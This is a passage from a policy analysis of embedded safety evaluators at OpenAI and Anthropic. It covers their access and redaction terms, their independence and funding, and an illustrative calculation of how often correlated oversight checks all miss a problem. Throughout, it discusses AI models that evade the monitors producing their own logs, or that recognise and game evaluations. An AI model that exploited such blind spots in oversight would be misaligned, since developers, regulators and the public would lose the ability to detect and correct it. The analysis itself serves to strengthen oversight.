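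All the published terms that cover redaction leave the developer some control over evidence. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board's Safety and Security Committee would see those results because it receives Transluce's complete findings.

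Statements by employees follow a separate rule. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes by individual staff, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that is most useful when the logs are wrong. The critic Sydney Von Arx, quoted by NPR, says employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

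OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Its agreement with Transluce also lets OpenAI screen individual assessors for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before approving them. These are sensible grounds, but the company being assessed applies them. Anyone judging Transluce's independence should ask how many people OpenAI has turned away and why. Transluce has promised to publish a similar record of its access requests, showing which ones OpenAI approved or declined.

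*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but if a model is evading its monitors, the delay is safe only if the company stops using the model in the meantime.

Transluce's published list of terms does not cover ending the pilot early, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could remove METR whenever it chose. No law currently requires OpenAI or Anthropic to keep an evaluator on its premises.

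### The Forum's conditions and the assurance levels

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter setting out what embedded evaluation needs to be credible. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions, which the agreements meet to different degrees:

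| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and keep editorial control | METR largely meets this; Accenture, another evaluator, has a large business partnership with Anthropic | Transluce largely meets this; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Several organisations with different views and expertise | Partly: METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with others in talks | Mostly: four organisations with different subjects |
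| Openness about methods, terms and findings, with narrow redactions and direct contact with the board | Partly: METR publishes its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Partly: Transluce can reach the board committee, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation | Unclear: Anthropic can't veto conclusions, but access depends on its consent | Unclear: Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI controls further access |
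| Access like that of senior staff who assess risk | Nearly | No, according to Transluce and Apollo |

The letter and practice differ most on redaction. The signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public at the time, so in principle this right could cover nearly all of the evaluator's evidence.

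Some of the signatories, including Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, run evaluation organizations that would benefit from the access they ask for. The conditions are still a reasonable standard, because many other signatories have no such interest and the conditions would also restrict the evaluators. The letter describes the conditions as a minimum and warns against using embedded evaluation to replace other oversight.

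*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a different scale, with four assurance levels that range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that can withstand deception. The OpenAI pilots are closest to the lowest level, since each has a limited subject and the Transluce and Apollo pilots also have end dates. METR's position at Anthropic could reach a higher level if it becomes permanent. Neither arrangement is near the top level, because the evaluators rely on records the developer supplies and access it can refuse.

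This danger may be even harder for an auditor to deal with than the usual problem of a dishonest company. Even if an honest developer handed over every record it had, those records could mislead both the developer and the auditor if the model had evaded the monitor that produced them.

### How independent the evaluators are

Critics of these arrangements doubt that the evaluators are separate enough from the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. Gyges quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors are backed by government power, and that METR has about 35 employees to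 examine a company with thousands.

The second part of that argument is stronger than the first. We can't tell from a social tie whether somebody overlooked a danger, but six people clearly can't examine everything in a company of that size. They have to choose what to examine, and if they choose based on what the developer's staff tell them, they may look where the developer has already looked.

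An overseer's funding can also compromise its independence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and neither company gave Transluce money directly. The policy forbids funding that would give a donor editorial control.

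Funding from many separate donors is safer than a contract with one company, because the donors can't easily threaten an evaluator together. But employees often hold shares in their employer, so a report that damaged the company could leave them with less to give. Their donations could also give an evaluator a reason to be harsher on the company's competitors. Transluce took part in the OpenAI pilot, and a third of its 2025 revenue came from people who work for OpenAI's main rival. This doesn't show that Transluce would bias a finding in either direction, and outsiders can consider the question only because Transluce published the figures.

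The Forum has a longer standard called AEF-1, which Transluce uses for its conflict policy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has several gaps:

- The employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.
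- Relationships with family, friends and former colleagues get lenient treatment.
- Donors may have stakes in AI companies that nobody discloses.
- An evaluator may soften its findings in the hope that the developer will invite it back.

Standard-setters could close the first four gaps with better rules. The last gap is harder to close, because an evaluator that takes no money still needs access. For a non-profit evaluator, V is the value of future access instead of the profit from a client's future business, as it was in the earlier example of a paid auditor. Future access could matter as much to the evaluator's staff as money would. Only a legal right to access, or someone other than the developer deciding who gets it, would remove this incentive.

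A pending offer can be to buy an organisation as well as to hire a person. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A good conflict-of-interest rule would require evaluators to disclose such approaches, whether or not they accept them.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophes from AI. Evaluators with this outlook would probably be more alarmed by a model that evades monitoring, so these ties are a weak reason to expect leniency about it. But a shared outlook could still lead several organisations to investigate the same scenarios and neglect others.

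The first argument for the evaluators is that experts are scarce. An agency that excluded everyone with ties to the developers might be left with people who couldn't detect a model that hides its behaviour. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Transluce is accepting computing and workspace for the OpenAI pilot, but no other payment.

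The evaluators' public record also counts in their favour. METR said that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold, and both Apollo and Transluce said that OpenAI gave them less access than an employee has. In June METR volunteered that OpenAI had a legal right to block some of its conclusions, and told readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please developers would probably not publish these statements. They are good evidence that the evaluators are candid about what they know, but they can't show how often the evaluators miss a hidden danger.

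The evaluators may miss the same problems even if they are completely candid. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests. Four evaluators with no financial conflicts of interest would all face this problem and the risk that the model recognises their tests.

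An assessor should put the evaluators in one group for the calculation, because they draw on the same small field and depend on the developer's permission. They can still contribute a lot to oversight, but four evaluators at OpenAI should not count as four independent checks.

### What the checks share

The next table sets out what each check has in common with the others. "Not public" means that an assessor would have to ask.

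| Check | Money | Careers | Facts | AI tools | Political superior | Power to stop internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Donors, including some developers' staff; free computing | Small field with close links to developers | Developer's models, records and staff | Partly the developer's; Transluce can use some of its own | None | None |
| Company board | The company or its controlling foundation | Often business and technology | Managers' reports, and evaluators' reports where agreed | Not public | None | Yes, though a committee's power may cover only releases |
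| US testing body | Federal budget | Government and the same small field | Models that developers share | Not public | President | None |
| UK AISI | UK government | Government and the same small field | Models that developers share, and its own tests | Its own monitors, among others | UK ministers | None |
| European Commission | EU budget | Mainly officials and lawyers | Developers' replies, and records it can demand | Not public | The Commission's leaders | Uncertain for a model used only internally |
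| State attorneys general | State budgets | Mainly lawyers | Developers' required reports, and whistleblowers | Not public | Voters | Only through a court |

The money and political columns are fairly reassuring. No single donor or politician controls most of the checks, and a US president who wanted to protect a developer would have no power over the Commission, AISI or California's attorney general. The careers column is more worrying for the evaluators and testing bodies, but less so for the lawyers.

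The facts column is the weakest because nearly every check begins with what the developer knows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on several companies' most capable internal models and on the companies' own accounts of how they monitored AI. METR had unusually good access and also ran its own tests. But if a model had evaded a company's monitoring, the company would have given METR a wrong account without knowing it.

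A board, a regulator and an attorney general could then all receive the same mistaken assurance. Whistleblowers don't help much either, because employees can report only what they have noticed. The main exceptions are evaluators who read raw transcripts the monitor passed as harmless, and outside victims who notice an attack, as happened with the German wiki.

### Calculating how often every check would miss it

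Counting the US and UK testing bodies as one, because both rely on models that developers choose to share, leaves five checks. Suppose each of them fails to raise an alarm in 20% of cases (p = 0.2). Nobody has measured this rate or β, the fraction of misses with a common cause, so these results illustrate the method and are not estimates of the real risk:

| β | Chance that all five miss | Roughly |
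|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1 in 25 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The lower rows are more plausible for this danger because the checks depend so much on the developer's own monitoring. A miss rate of 20% is also optimistic, since some evaluators are present for only a few weeks and state officials see mainly summaries. If each check missed half of these cases and β were 0.5, about one case in four would get past all five checks.

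A decision-maker may not need a better estimate of β. Suppose the highest acceptable risk for an irreversible danger is 1 in 1,000. With p = 0.2, five checks would meet that limit only if β were below about 0.003, meaning hardly any misses had a common cause. The facts column alone makes this very hard to believe, so on these assumptions the present checks fall well short of that limit.

### The change that would help most

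The calculation counts an alarm as a success, but an alarm doesn't stop anything by itself. Suppose only the board can quickly halt internal use, and it acts on 80% of alarms. With β = 0.5, at least one check raises an alarm in 90% of cases, so the company stops using the model in 72% of cases.

The following table compares several improvements, again with invented figures. A "separate view" means that one of the five checks gets evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's monitoring. That check still misses 20%, but its misses become independent of the others.

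| Change | Every check misses | The company keeps using the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 28% |
| Add a sixth check that relies on the same facts | 10% | 28% |
| Halve each check's own misses, leaving the common cause | 10% | 28% |
| Give one check a separate view | 2% | 22% |
| Let a second body halt internal use, acting independently on 80% of alarms | 10% | 14% |
| Both of the last two | 2% | 6% |

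One check with a separate view lowers the chance that every check misses from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50, more than any other single change in the table. Even if that check missed 40% of cases, twice as many as the others, the chance would still fall to 1 in 25. Adding another regulator that read the developer's reports would make almost no difference.

An evaluator could get a separate view by choosing a random sample of raw records from internal use and reading them with tools the developer did not build. It could also compare the model's reported activity with logs of network traffic and computing power, kept on systems the model cannot alter. METR's work on OpenAI's largest training run comes closest to this, because METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access and searches for failures that the monitors missed. That work would need to cover internal use as well as training, and continue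 for as long as OpenAI uses the model.

The second body matters even more for whether the company stops. A regulator would be a better choice than another internal committee, because competition and the cost of delay could make two internal bodies hesitate over the same cases. The European Commission would be the obvious candidate if its powers clearly covered internal use. In the United States, giving a regulator this role would take a new law. The proposed laws on licensed verifiers would help with this danger only if they guaranteed verifiers access to internal records and gave a public authority the power to act on their findings.

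Embedded evaluators could connect the two reforms by sending their unredacted findings to that authority as well as to the board. Developers would have good reason to worry about leaks, so the authority would need strict security. It could act on the findings without publishing them.

EconoTimes reported in December that Anthropic had introduced a 14-day wait before it can use newly trained frontier models for research. If evaluators could search the training records during those two weeks, and a regulator could extend the wait when they found a problem, they could stop the model before the company started to rely on it.
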